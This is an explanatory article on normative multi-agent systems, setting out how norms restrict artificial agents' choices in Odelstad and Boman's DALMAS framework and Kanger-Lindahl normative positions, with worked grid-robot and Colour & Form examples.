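# Normative systems in multi-agent systems: how norms limit the actions that artificial agents may choose

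## What does it mean to regulate artificial agents by norms?

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several agents, which may be programs or robots, act in a shared environment. In a normative multi-agent system, they also act under norms, which are rules about what an agent must, may and may not do. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) defined the field as the intersection of normative systems and multi-agent systems. They argued that norms are a key element of human social intelligence, and conjectured that norms may therefore be essential for artificial agents that work with people. A more practical reason to study the subject is that robots in a shared space get in each other's way.

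Much of the theory depends on the rule that an agent takes the action it prefers most among those the norms allow.

### A robot with four routes

A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a surgical unit, and its program ranks routes only by speed. The stairs would take two minutes, but the robot has wheels and cannot climb them. The route through an isolation ward takes four minutes, the main corridor six, and a detour through the basement nine. Under the hospital's rules, no delivery robot may enter an isolation ward, so the robot takes the main corridor.

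The robot is an agent in a minimal sense. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) defined an agent as anything that has a state and performs actions that move it from one state to another, though they conceded that this might be too little to call something an agent. A state describes everything the model tracks at one moment: where each robot is, what it carries, and which wards are under isolation. The state an action produces is its outcome.

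*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2004) gives the fullest statement of the choice rule. It treats an action as a mathematical function, where a(ω, r) = s means that agent ω, by performing act a in state r, brings about state s. Each action therefore has exactly one outcome in a given state, unaffected by chance or by another agent's simultaneous move. This simplification is workable because the agents take turns. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, all agents move at once, so the result of a car's left turn at an intersection depends on the other cars. An action there leads to a set of possible next states, and the set shrinks once the traffic rules in force are known.

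A preference ordering ranks an agent's actions by their outcomes. For any two actions, it must rank one at least as good as the other, and they tie if this holds both ways. The ranking must also be consistent, so if a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. The ordering doesn't show how much better one action is than another, and "preference" implies nothing about feelings. Odelstad and Boman put the agent's "wish" or "desire" in quotation marks and mean only such a ranking.

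The robot cannot use the stairs, and a norm forbids it to go through the ward. An action is feasible if the agent is able to perform it in the present state, whether or not a norm forbids it. An action is permitted if it is feasible and no norm in force forbids it. The robot has three feasible routes (ward, corridor, basement), and two of them are permitted (corridor, basement). Both sets vary with the state. If the basement lift breaks down, the basement route stops being feasible, and when the isolation ends, the ward becomes permitted. *Artificial Social Systems* (Moses and Tennenholtz, 1995) makes the same distinction. In each of its states, an agent has a set of actions that it is physically capable of, and the rules of the system restrict it to a smaller set.

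The hospital's rule has changed what the robot does but not its preferences, so the robot still ranks the ward route first.

### Norms and normative systems

Norms are usually understood as standards of behaviour, and they can be sorted by who issues and enforces them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish four types. Legal norms need one body to issue them and another to enforce them. Social norms often arise from interactions within a community, as when colleagues settle on a normal amount of work and then criticise or shun people who do much more or much less. Moral norms require no authority, and rational norms include the axioms of logic and the equilibria of games.

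Odelstad and Boman set these differences aside and define a norm by its form alone, as a conditional rule that attaches a normative consequence (must, may, may not) to a descriptive condition, which they call the ground. In the hospital, the ground is that a ward is under isolation, and the consequence is that a delivery robot may not enter it. Because only the form counts, they take talk of norms for machines literally. Their definition leaves open where a norm gets its authority and why any agent would follow it. These questions are not pressing for a robot whose designer has written the norm into its program, but they become so when the agent can decide whether to comply.

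Prohibition, permission and obligation can all be defined by what an agent may not do. An action is prohibited if the agent may not perform it, permitted if no norm prohibits it, and obligatory if the agent may not leave it undone. Odelstad and Boman start from the operator "Shall" and use it to define "May", so that an agent may bring something about if it is not the case that it shall refrain from doing so. An obligation can therefore work by prohibiting the alternatives. If the robot must give way to a stretcher, the norm rules out every action except giving way.

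In one model, all feasible actions start out as permitted and the norms then remove some of them, so whatever the norms do not mention is allowed. A footnote in the paper points out that prohibition and permission can be related in other ways. A cautious hospital, for example, might list approved routes and prohibit all others.

A normative system is a set of norms together with everything that follows from them. Suppose a hospital bars delivery robots from wards under isolation, and its definitions count any ward with a measles patient as under isolation. It follows that no delivery robot may enter a ward with a measles patient, even though nobody wrote that rule down. If Ward 6 then admits a measles patient, it follows that a particular delivery robot may not enter Ward 6. Odelstad and Boman distinguish between inferring a general rule for a kind of case and inferring a verdict on an individual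 case.

They also insist that a list of what each agent may do at the moment is not a normative system. Such a list goes out of date whenever a robot moves or a ward reopens, but the links between conditions and consequences, which make up the system, remain. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, 2015) uses the term more broadly, for any system where norms play a role in its behaviour and describing it requires normative concepts. By that definition the whole hospital would qualify, including the robots. The choice rule requires the narrower sense, in which the system is the rules alone.

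### Norms that agents can and cannot break

A hospital could make its rule about isolation wards effective in two ways. It could prevent robots from entering the wards, or it could leave them able to enter and respond to violations afterwards, for example by taking the offending robot out of service for a day.

A designer can make a norm unbreakable by building it into the system so that agents cannot choose a forbidden action. The literature calls this regimentation, and Alechina and colleagues describe an internal and an external variety. In the internal variety, the designer puts the norm into the agent's own decision procedure, so that everything the agent does complies with it. This requires control over the agent's program, which a hospital has over its own robots but may not have over a supplier's. In the external variety, the surrounding system enforces the norm by ignoring a forbidden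 action or undoing its effects. For example, a message system can block certain messages. This requires control over what the agents' actions bring about.

A breakable norm is one that an agent can violate, usually at the risk of a sanction. To enforce it, the system must be able to observe violations, just as the police can fine only drivers whose speed they can measure. In return, the designer gets flexibility. Alechina and colleagues hold that regimentation significantly reduces agents' autonomy, whereas sanctions leave an agent free to break a rule when it has reason to. For example, a robot with an urgent delivery might go through an isolation ward and accept the penalty. Whether this freedom is desirable depends on how bad the violation is, and most hospitals would presumably want an unbreakable norm for an isolation ward.

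In Odelstad and Boman's model the norms are unbreakable, like the rules that make up a game. Sliding a bishop straight up the board, for example, does not count as a chess move. The robot will therefore never take the ward route, but Odelstad and Boman still call the route feasible because they keep "can" and "may" apart. This distinction is useful because the two kinds of limit change in different ways. The hospital can lift the rule against the ward route this evening, whereas using the stairs would take a different robot, because this one has wheels. The distinction also makes it possible to work out how much time a norm adds, which in this case is two minutes per delivery. The same notation can also serve for breakable norms, where an agent that breaks a rule might thereby give other agents the right, though possibly not the duty, to punish it.

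### Where the idea came from

The notion of a normative system comes from the philosophy of law. In *Algunas consideraciones sobre los sistemas jurídicos*, Bulygin calls it almost a commonplace that a country's legal norms form a system, and notes that philosophers from Bentham and Austin to Kelsen and Hart tried to explain what kind of system it is. He and Carlos Alchourrón offered an analytical model of such a system in *Normative Systems* (1971). Odelstad and Boman take their vocabulary of cases and solutions from that book. In this vocabulary, a norm correlates a type of case with a normative answer.

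The idea of choice within limits came from economics. The textbook consumer has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, and buys whatever gives the highest number. By the time Odelstad and Boman wrote, some researchers had spent two decades studying how norms, including legal rules, restrict what such a consumer does. The economist Amartya Sen described a model of this kind in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), in which a person deliberately confines herself to a permissible part of the menu and then chooses from that part an option to which she prefers no other. Sen's chooser imposes the restriction on herself, while a robot normally gets it from a designer, but the calculation is the same.

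Computer scientists came to restricted choice through a practical problem. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992), in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, gave a preliminary report on what they called social laws, and their journal article followed three years later. They were concerned with a Stanford project that planned to have about a hundred mobile robots in one building, each programmed separately by members of the department. A single programmer in charge of every robot would have to foresee all their interactions, and would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. If nobody restricted the robots in advance, they might have to negotiate at every step or overwhelm a central controller with requests. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle course, in which robots are programmed separately but follow shared laws that limit their actions. If every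 robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, head-on collisions cannot happen, and no robot has to consult anyone. They credited Moses and Tennenholtz with having made the idea explicit.

A social law is a restriction on the actions of all agents in a system, and a designer usually chooses it to achieve some overall goal. The designer sets the restriction "off-line", before the agents start to act (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000).

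Boman came to the subject from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under risk. The title of his 1997 workshop paper, *Norms as Constraints on Real-Time Autonomous Agent Action*, gives the main idea. In the version he had worked out by 1999, each agent consults a decision module that evaluates its options, often using vague or imprecise information. The norms constrain these evaluations for all agents alike, so the module never recommends an action that violates a norm. The agents comply because they are assumed to take the module's advice. With Odelstad, he later left out vagueness and risk to study how preferences and norms interact in as simple a setting as possible.

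### Freedom within limits

Odelstad and Boman ask how to reconcile the autonomy of the individual with the rationality of the group, an old problem in political thought. They look for a formal framework that would solve it for artificial agents. They do not claim to solve it for citizens and states, but they hope that such model systems might also help us understand human societies.

Moses and Tennenholtz imagine an intersection that each agent may enter whenever it likes. No agent has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing, because its safety depends on what the others do. A rule about who goes first takes an option away from every agent but gives each one a safe crossing it can rely on. An agent can therefore achieve more under a restriction than without one, provided the restriction also binds the others.

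Odelstad and Boman argue that norms define an agent's *Spielraum*, a German word for room to move. Within these limits, the agent follows its own preference ordering. Odelstad and Boman give the example of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid of squares. Each robot tries to gather as much waste as it can and may move one square at a time, north, south, east or west. The norms limit how close it may come to another robot, but the robot decides which waste to collect and in what order.

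How well norms serve the group depends on which actions they forbid. Shoham and Tennenholtz observe that banning all movement would prevent their robots from colliding, but no robot would reach its destination. Odelstad and Boman say they are defending only the form of the norms and their place in the agent's design, not the particular norms in their example. The model guarantees that agents stay within the limits, but the result is rational for the group only if the norms are well chosen.

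## How does an agent choose when it has both preferences and norms?

Odelstad and Boman built their choice rule into an abstract design called DALMAS, short for "deontic-action-logic multi-agent system". "Deontic" means relating to obligation and permission. The design is abstract because it specifies which parts a system must have and how they fit together, but not how to program them. Their main illustration is the team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid.

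### The parts of the model

A DALMAS has seven parts. In the table, ω stands for any agent and s for any state.

| Symbol | Part | For the waste robots |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | the set of agents | the robots |
| S | the set of states | every arrangement of robots and waste on the grid |
| A | the set of actions | moving north, south, east or west |
| Af(ω, s) | the feasible set | the moves that keep the robot on the grid |
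| Δ(ω, s) | the deontic structure, which gives the normative status of the feasible actions | the moves that no norm forbids |
| Π(ω, s) | the preference structure, which ranks the feasible actions | a ranking of moves by the states they lead to |
| Γ(ω, s) | the choice set | the best of the permitted moves |

Each square on the grid has a column number and a row number, so (2, 5) is the square in column 2 and row 5. A state records where every robot stands, how much waste lies on every square, and how much each robot has collected so far. At the start, no robot has collected anything.

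The action "east" is a function that adds one to the robot's column number, adds the waste on the new square to the robot's total, and sets the waste on that square to zero. The other robots stay where they are. The function takes the agent as an input, so all the robots can share the same four actions.

Whether a move is feasible, permitted or preferred depends on the situation, which Odelstad and Boman define as a pair ⟨ω, s⟩, where ω is the agent whose turn it is and s is the current state. The same move can therefore be permitted for one robot and forbidden for its neighbour.

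The designer gives each robot a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state. The robot ranks action a at least as high as action b exactly when U(a(ω, s)) ≥ U(b(ω, s)), where a(ω, s) and b(ω, s) are the states the two actions would produce. Odelstad and Boman want utility to depend on waste per unit of time or distance, but they leave the formula open. In the simplest version, utility is the robot's total waste so far, and the robot ranks its moves by the waste on the squares they lead to.

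Hjelmblom and Odelstad (2009), in *jDALMAS*, describe a working program with slightly different robots. These pick up waste from the square where they start a move, and they have a fifth action, "pass", in which they stay put and collect any waste beneath them. The utility of a move depends on the waste in the squares around its target. When all the neighbouring squares are empty, a robot that counts only the waste on the next square ranks all four moves equally, but one that also counts the surroundings heads for waste two squares away.

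### The choice rule

The general definition allows Δ and Π to be quite rich. A preference structure might include information about how much better one action is than another, for instance. In what Odelstad and Boman call a *simple* DALMAS, Δ(ω, s) is just the set of permitted actions, and Π(ω, s) is a preference ordering of the feasible actions. The choice set is then

Γ(ω, s) = {x ∈ Δ(ω, s) : x ≿ y for all y ∈ Δ(ω, s)}

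where x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y. In words, the choice set contains each permitted action that is at least as good as every other permitted action.

Suppose robot 1 is at (2, 5), robot 2 is at (5, 5), and it is robot 1's turn. The utilities below are invented for illustration. Each is the amount of waste on the square the robot would reach.

| Move | New square | Utility (invented) | Permitted? | In the choice set? |
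|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | (3, 5) | 10 | no | no |
| North | (2, 6) | 4 | yes | yes |
| South | (2, 4) | 4 | yes | yes |
| West | (1, 5) | 1 | yes | no |

East is forbidden because it would bring robot 1 too close to robot 2. North and south tie for best among the three remaining moves, so the choice set is {north, south}.

The formula compares x only with other permitted actions. If x had to be at least as good as every feasible action, north and south would both fail because the agent prefers east to both, and the choice set would be empty.

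A norm affects what the robot does only if it forbids something the robot might otherwise have chosen, so an additional norm against moving west would change nothing here. Only the order of the utilities matters, not their size. In this model, no amount of waste can outweigh a norm, so robot 1 would still go north or south even if the square to the east held 10,000 units.

Odelstad (2009), in *An essay on msic-systems*, suggests the name *Agent oeconomicus norma* for an agent of this kind, after *Homo oeconomicus*, the utility-maximising human of economic theory. He also describes work in progress with Ulla Ahonen-Jonnarth on a possible application, a robot that decides which trees to remove from a young forest. One norm requires the robot to save a tree if it is the only undamaged one of a desirable diameter in its area. Another permits, but does not require, the robot to remove a damaged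 tree that is too thin if the area has at least one undamaged tree of a desirable diameter. Norms like these often leave the robot with several options, and it must then use its utility function to choose among them.

### Turns, ties and runs

The seven parts do not determine which agent moves next, or which action an agent takes when its choice set contains more than one, as robot 1's does. Odelstad and Boman therefore define a *deterministic* DALMAS, which has two further parts. The turn operator τ assigns to each agent the agent that moves after it, and the tie-breaking function γ selects one action from a set of equally good ones. If γ selects north whenever north and south tie, robot 1 moves to (2, 6) and collects 4 units of waste. Robot 2 then takes its turn.

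A single formula describes the whole step:

f(ω, s) = ⟨τ(ω), [γ(Γ(ω, s))](ω, s)⟩

Γ(ω, s) is the set of best permitted actions for agent ω in state s, and γ picks one of them. Applying that action to the agent and the state gives the new state, and τ(ω) is the next agent to move. The new state and the next agent form another situation, which f can take as its next input.

Odelstad and Boman call the sequence of situations that results from k such steps a *k-event run*. The sequence includes the initial situation, so it contains k + 1 situations. The initial situation determines the entire run, so the system is a dynamical system.

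The three-event run from the example could continue as follows, again with invented amounts. Robot 2 finds 6 units of waste to its east and less everywhere else, so it moves to (6, 5). Robot 1, now at (2, 6), finds 3 units to its north and nothing on the other neighbouring squares, so it moves to (2, 7).

The tie-breaking function depends only on the set of tied actions, not on which robot is moving or where. If it selects north over south once, it does so in every tie between those two moves, for every robot. A team could therefore drift north even though no robot prefers north and no norm requires it. A designer could avoid this by breaking ties at random, but the system would then no longer be deterministic.

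Hjelmblom and Odelstad also programmed a system called Colour & Form, which is small enough to work through by hand. It has two agents, chroma and forma. Each is black or white and is either a circle or a square. On its turn, an agent must change either its colour or its form. Chroma prefers to change its colour, and forma prefers to change its form. The only norm forbids a change that would make the two agents identical.

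Suppose that chroma starts as a black circle and forma as a white square, and chroma moves first.

1. Chroma turns white, as it prefers.
2. Forma would prefer to become a circle, but then both agents would be white circles, so it turns black.
3. Chroma turns black, again as it prefers.
4. Forma still cannot become a circle, because both would then be black circles, so it turns white.

The system is now back in its initial situation, and the same four moves repeat forever. Chroma always gets its first preference, and forma never does.

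A different starting position reverses this. Suppose both agents start white, with chroma a circle and forma a square. Chroma turns black, and forma becomes a circle. From then on, changing colour would always make chroma identical to forma, so chroma has to change its form on every turn while forma does as it prefers. The norm is worded the same for both agents, but in the long run it restricts only one of them, and the starting position determines which.

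Chroma's preferences also show why Π must take the state as an input. When chroma is a black circle, it would rather become a white circle than a black square, but when it is a white square, it prefers the black square. A fixed utility function over states could not produce both rankings, because it would rank the two outcomes the same way whatever the current state. The waste robots have fixed utility functions, but the general definition does not require them.

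These programs use Prolog, a logic-based programming language. The user enters the agents, actions and norms and can then ask for the next situation. Odelstad reports that the Prolog program responds without notably long delays, which he takes as informal evidence that the model is not too demanding to compute.

### What the model assumes

Odelstad and Boman describe DALMAS as a simplification for conceptual work and computer simulation. They also intend it as a broad framework for studying how norms regulate agents, and ask whether its definition excludes anything essential.

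All agents share one clock and only one acts at a time, whereas real robots move simultaneously. Odelstad and Boman point out that a designer can include a pass action and make the clock cycles very short, so that agents can act almost whenever they like.

This solves most timing problems but does not handle joint action. When two robots lift a heavy drum together, the result depends on both acting at once, so a designer would have to split the lift into artificial half-steps. Hjelmblom's *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* generalised the framework but left simultaneous action to future papers. His *Normative Positions within Norm-regulated Transition System Situations* (2014) explicitly assumes that while one agent acts, no other agent does, and neither does the environment, which he says we may regard as a special kind of agent. Treating the environment as an agent would give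 it its own turn and so allow for changes that no robot causes. Odelstad raises this possibility for the forest, where nature or even individual trees might count as agents if the simulation includes growth.

The model also assumes complete and correct information. Both Δ and Π take the whole state as input, as though each robot knew where all the others were and how much waste lay on every square. In practice, the robots may need much less, because a designer can write a utility function that ignores distant squares, as Hjelmblom and Odelstad did. The forest robot would need something similar, because it has to decide from its immediate surroundings and the area already cleared.

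Errors are harder to accommodate. If robot 1's sensor placed robot 2 one square too far east, robot 1 would conclude that it could move east. It would then break the norm without knowing it, which cannot happen in a DALMAS.

In the DALMAS model, an action has exactly one result in each state. Odelstad and Boman took this idea from decision theory, citing the statistician Leonard Savage, who defined an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. Savage's decision-maker does not know which state the world is in, and so must weigh the possible consequences by their probability. DALMAS leaves out this uncertainty, and Hjelmblom's later framework is also limited to actions with a single certain result.

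Suppose instead that a robot's wheels slip once in a hundred moves and carry it one square too far. A move might then have a 99% chance of an acceptable result and a 1% chance of a forbidden one. The choice rule doesn't specify whether that 1% chance is enough to forbid the move, so somebody would have to decide.

The waste robots look only one step ahead and do not anticipate what others will do. In the example, robot 1 collects 7 units, 4 on its first turn and 3 on its second. If it had been able to pass on its first turn, it could have waited for robot 2 to move away, then gone east and collected 10. But the rule would still select north, because passing collects nothing at first. A designer could partly correct for this by giving higher utility to states with good prospects, since the rule accepts any ranking of the feasible actions.

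Everything in the model depends on the current state, but Odelstad and Boman point out that a designer can include the past in that state. They start from *primary* states, which describe only the present. A full state has the form ⟨p, ⟨p₁, …, pₙ⟩⟩, where p is the present primary state and p₁ to pₙ are earlier ones. Two full states can have the same p but different histories, so the same action can have different results in each. For example, a floor might give way on the third crossing. A norm could also depend on the history, for instance by forbidding a robot to return to a square it has just left.

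A designer can also record past actions or past situations, including whose turn it was. In a deterministic DALMAS, past actions determine past situations, but the reverse is not always true, because two different actions may have the same result. Norms in Hjelmblom's framework forbid kinds of change from one state to the next, so they cannot directly forbid an action by name. He therefore makes the last action performed part of each state, so that a norm can forbid an action by forbidding any move to a state in which it was the last one performed.

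The reply succeeds, but it enlarges the state space. On a ten-by-ten grid, there are 9,900 ways to place two robots on different squares. If the state also includes their previous placement, there are 98 million combinations, but only a small fraction of them can occur, because the two placements must be a single move apart.

Agents in a DALMAS cannot break norms, so moving an action from the forbidden set to the infeasible set would not change any run. The waste-collector example comes close to mixing the two, because its definition of a state does not allow two robots on one square, and one of its norms also forbids a robot to move onto an occupied square. Odelstad and Boman's notation could also express breakable norms, but an agent that sometimes breaks them would need a different choice rule, because the DALMAS rule never selects a forbidden action.

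The norms also stay the same throughout a run. Odelstad and Boman mention another kind of norm, which would give some agents a legislator's power to change the rules for everyone. In Hjelmblom's framework, no action can change the norms because they are not part of the state. He suggests exploring what happens if they are made part of it, which would let an agent choose an action that changes the rules for its own next turn.

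## How does a norm about results forbid a particular action?

The waste robots' norms limit how close one robot may come to another, rather than whether it may move north, south, east or west. Distance is a feature of the state a move leads to, but the choice rule starts from a set of permitted moves. Odelstad and Boman therefore need a procedure to work out which moves a norm about states forbids. They express each norm in a vocabulary from the philosophy of law, then compare the state before a move with the state after it.

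An example in *Instrumentalization of Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations* (Hjelmblom, 2014) shows why a designer might want norms of this form. Male and female agents take turns either staying where they are or moving left or right through a doorway between three rooms. The only norm is that no male and female agent may end up alone together in a room. An agent could break it by joining a lone agent of the opposite sex, or by walking out of a room and leaving one male and one female agent behind. A designer who tried to list the forbidden moves might overlook the departures, and the list would change whenever anyone moved. In the starting position, the female agent f1 prefers going left to staying, but going left would leave her alone with the male agent m2, so the norm permits her only to stay.

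### Shall, May and Do

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Stig Kanger, who wanted to state precisely what it means to have a right. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld had described eight fundamental legal notions in 1913, and his work inspired Kanger to build such notions out of a few logical operators:

- Shall p means that p shall be the case.
- May p means that p may be the case, in the sense that nothing requires it not to be.
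- Do(x, q) means that agent x sees to it that q.

The operators are useful because "not" can go in several places, and its position changes the meaning. Odelstad gives three examples, two of them from the legal philosopher Lars Lindahl.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Shall Do(x, q) | A borrower shall see to it that the lender gets her money back. |
| Shall Do(x, not-q) | A dog's owner shall see to it that the dog does not foul public places. |
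| Shall not-Do(x, not-q) | A shopkeeper shall not see to it that a passer-by does not walk outside his shop. |

The dog's owner must make sure a result happens, while the shopkeeper must only avoid preventing one. The shopkeeper has therefore done nothing wrong if the passer-by stays at home.

Kanger assumed very little about these operators. If x sees to it that q, then q is the case, so a failed attempt does not count as seeing to it that q. If p and q are logically equivalent, then seeing to it that p is the same as seeing to it that q. Whatever follows from something that shall be the case shall also be the case, and two things that shall each be the case shall be the case together. If p shall be the case, then it is not true that not-p shall be the case.

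For any q, exactly one of these is true of an agent: it sees to it that q, it sees to it that not-q, or it does neither, in which case it is passive with regard to q.

### The seven normative positions

Each of these three kinds of conduct is either permitted or not, which gives eight combinations. Kanger's assumptions rule out the combination in which all three are forbidden. The agent would then have to avoid seeing to it that q, seeing to it that not-q, and being passive. Since one of the three always applies, this requirement is a contradiction, and the logic does not allow contradictory requirements.

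The seven remaining combinations are the one-agent normative positions, which Lindahl worked out in *Position and Change* (1977). In the table, d is the condition "the door is open".

| Position | May see to it that d? | May be passive? | May see to it that not-d? | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | yes | yes | The robot may open the door, close it or leave it alone. |
| T2 | yes | yes | no | It may open the door or leave it alone, but may not close it. |
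| T3 | yes | no | yes | It may open or close the door, but may not leave it alone. |
| T4 | no | yes | yes | It may close the door or leave it alone, but may not open it. |
| T5 | yes | no | no | It shall see to it that the door is open. |
| T6 | no | yes | no | It shall leave the door alone. |
| T7 | no | no | yes | It shall see to it that the door is closed. |

T5, T6 and T7 are obligations because each permits only one kind of conduct. Replacing d with its opposite, "the door is closed", swaps T2 with T4 and T5 with T7, and leaves the other three unchanged.

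Every agent is in exactly one of these positions for any given condition. Ordinary sentences are usually less specific. "The robot may open the door" is true in T1, T2, T3 and T5, and "the robot may not open the door" is true in T4, T6 and T7. To translate such a sentence exactly, a designer has to join several positions with "or", which causes difficulties later.

Lindahl's theory was a tool for analysing law and politics, and computer scientists began to apply it in the 1990s. Odelstad and Boman tested whether an artificial agent could also use it to decide what to do.

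### Comparing the states before and after an action

In this model, the ground of a norm is a condition on the present state, and the norm applies to the agent whose turn it is. The consequence gives that agent one of the seven positions with regard to a condition in the next state. For example, a norm could have "the ward is under isolation" as its ground and "T7 with regard to the door being open" as its consequence.

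To find what a position forbids, Odelstad and Boman look for the parts of its definition that contain "may not". The only such part of T2 is that the agent may not see to it that not-d. If d is true before an action and false after it, the agent has seen to it that not-d. T2 therefore forbids any action that turns d from true to false.

T3 also has a single "may not" part, which forbids passivity. Odelstad and Boman count an agent as passive with regard to d if d has the same truth value before and after the action. T3 therefore forbids any action that leaves d as it was. They say that the other positions can be analysed in the same way, and arrive at these rules:

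| Position | It forbids an action if |
|---|---|
| T1 | (never) |
| T2 | d is true before the action and false after it |
| T3 | d is the same before and after the action |
| T4 | d is false before the action and true after it |
| T5 | d is false after the action |
| T6 | d changes from true to false or from false to true |
| T7 | d is true after the action |

The procedure eliminates every feasible action that at least one norm forbids. A norm's conditions can concern several agents. For example, a norm about the distance between two robots applies to the moving robot paired with each of the others, and a move that would violate the norm for any one pair is forbidden.

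This requires a lot of checking in a large team. Hjelmblom estimates that the worst-case time to test one norm grows in proportion to n^ν, where n is the number of agents and ν is the number of agents the norm's conditions refer to. For a norm about pairs, there are 100 combinations to check with ten robots and 10,000 with a hundred.

Only the "may not" parts eliminate anything, so an explicit permission has no effect on the permitted set. An action that no norm forbids is already permitted, and a permission cannot restore an action that another norm forbids. Suppose a designer writes one norm that leaves a robot free to do as it likes with a door (T1) and another, with the same ground, that requires the robot to keep it closed (T7). The two norms are inconsistent, because an agent can't be in both positions. The elimination procedure would not reveal the mistake, and the robot would keep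 the door closed.

T4 and T7 both forbid an agent to make a condition true, but if the condition is already true, T4 forbids nothing, whereas T7 forbids every action that fails to end it. Hjelmblom uses a T7 consequence in the three-room example. If a male and a female agent were alone in the leftmost room at the start, an agent in the rightmost room could not reach them in one move, so T7 would forbid every action open to it. Under T4, it could move freely. The problem does not arise if there is no such pair at the start, because the norm then prevents any agent from creating one.

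The rules also don't cover what happens during an action. On the grid this doesn't matter, because a robot moves only one square at a time. But if a hospital robot's single action were "go to the surgical unit", the rules could not forbid it for passing through an isolation ward on the way. Hjelmblom contrasts his framework with a logic of permission by van der Meyden, which represents an action by sequences of states and so includes the intermediate ones. A designer who uses the elimination rules would have to divide the journey into shorter actions.

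### The waste robots' eight norms

Odelstad and Boman surround each robot with a protected zone of three by three squares, with the robot in the middle. They call this the robot's von Neumann neighbourhood, but it is a Moore neighbourhood. A von Neumann neighbourhood contains only the central square and the four that share a side with it. Their formal definition of overlap also mistakenly makes the size of the zone depend on the number of overlapping squares, although their description in words makes clear that the size is fixed.

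The norms depend on how many squares two zones have in common. Let dx be the difference between the robots' column numbers and dy the difference between their row numbers. If neither difference is greater than 2, the zones share 3 − |dx| columns and 3 − |dy| rows, so

overlap = (3 − |dx|)(3 − |dy|)

If either difference is greater than 2, the overlap is 0. The possible values are as follows.

| | \|dy\| = 0 | \|dy\| = 1 | \|dy\| = 2 | \|dy\| ≥ 3 |
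|---|---|---|---|---|
| **\|dx\| = 0** | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| **\|dx\| = 1** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **\|dx\| = 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **\|dx\| ≥ 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An overlap of 9 would mean that both robots were on the same square. With an overlap of 6, their squares share a side, and with an overlap of 4, their squares touch only at a corner.

The next table gives the eight norms in plain words. The last column follows from the overlap values and the fact that a robot moves only one square at a time.

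| Norm | Content | Moves it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the zones do not overlap, the robot may not move so that they overlap by two or three squares. | from 0 to 2 or 3 |
| 2 | If the zones do not overlap, the robot may move so that they overlap by one square or not at all. | none |
| 3 | If the zones overlap by one or two squares, the robot may move so that they overlap by any number. | none |
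| 4 | The robot may move so that the zones overlap by six squares only if they already overlap by at least four. | from 3 to 6 |
| 5 | If the zones overlap by four squares, the robot shall move so that they do not overlap by three. | none |
| 6 | If the zones overlap by six squares, the robot must move so that they still overlap by at least four. | from 6 to 3 |
| 7 | The robot may never move so that the zones overlap by nine squares. | from 6 to 9 |
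| 8 | The robot may always move so that the zones do not overlap. | none |

In the earlier example, robot 1 stood at (2, 5) and robot 2 at (5, 5). The difference in columns is 3, so their zones do not overlap. If robot 1 moved east to (3, 5), the difference in columns would be 2 and the difference in rows 0, so the overlap would be (3 − 2)(3 − 0) = 3. Norm 1 forbids a move from no overlap to an overlap of three, so east is forbidden. A move north or south would leave the robots three columns apart, and a move west would leave them four apart. The overlap would remain 0, so all three moves are permitted.

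Odelstad and Boman call their normative system very primitive but concede that its meaning is hard to see. Only four of the eight norms ever eliminate a move. Norms 2, 3 and 8 are permissions, and norm 5 is an obligation that forbids something that cannot happen, since no single move changes the overlap from four to three.

Together, the norms prevent a robot from approaching another along the same row or column, but they allow it to enter the other's zone at a corner and continue until the two are side by side. If robot 2 stood still, robot 1 could go north twice, east twice and south twice. The overlap after each move would be 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, and no norm forbids any of these steps. Robot 1 would then be right beside robot 2 at (4, 5). It could not step back west from there, because that would reduce the overlap from six to three, which norm 6 forbids. It would have to step north or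 south instead.

### What if the condition already holds?

The elimination rules for T5 and T7 do not follow from the definition of passivity. Suppose T5 requires a robot to see to it that a door is open, and the door is already open. If the robot closes the door, it sees to it that the door is not open, which T5 forbids. If it leaves the door open, the condition is the same before and after, so the robot is passive by Odelstad and Boman's definition, which T5 also forbids. Read literally, T5 therefore forbids every action once the condition holds, and the robot could comply only if it found the door closed.

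T7 has the same problem in reverse. If a robot shall see to it that a door is not open, and the door is already closed, then leaving it closed is forbidden because it is passive, and opening it is forbidden too.

The published rules avoid this because the rule for T5 forbids only actions after which d is false, and the rule for T7 forbids only actions after which d is true. A robot that finds the door as it should be can therefore leave it alone. But Odelstad and Boman stipulate these rules and do not explain why T5 and T7 permit something that counts as passivity under their definition.

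The difference matters for their own example, because they translate norms 4 to 7 into T5 or T7 consequences. Norm 7 becomes an obligation to see to it that two different robots' zones do not overlap by nine squares. This condition holds in every state, because two robots can never share a square. On the literal reading, norm 7 would forbid every move in every situation, and norms 4, 5 and 6 would forbid every move whenever their grounds held.

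In everyday speech, a person who must see to it that a door is open can comply by leaving an open door open, and the dog's owner complies if the dog never fouls the pavement. The elimination rules fit this usage, but no definition that classifies actions one at a time can produce all of the rules. T5 permits only seeing to it that d, and T6 permits only passivity, but the rules for both allow a robot to leave an open door open. This action would therefore have to count both as seeing to it that the door is open and as passivity, which Kanger's definition does not allow.

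### Hjelmblom's four kinds of change

In 2013, Hjelmblom started instead from the changes that an action can make and asked which of them a norm could sensibly forbid. A condition d can stay true, become true, become false or stay false. A norm can forbid any combination of these four possibilities, including none, so there are 16 possible kinds of ban.

Hjelmblom judged nine of the 16 combinations meaningful. If d is true before an action, it must either stay true or become false, so a norm that forbids both forbids every action whenever d is true. A norm that forbids d both to become true and to stay false likewise forbids every action whenever d is false. He excluded all seven combinations with either of these effects, arguing that an action can influence only the next state. It makes little sense to forbid an agent every action because of something it can no longer change.

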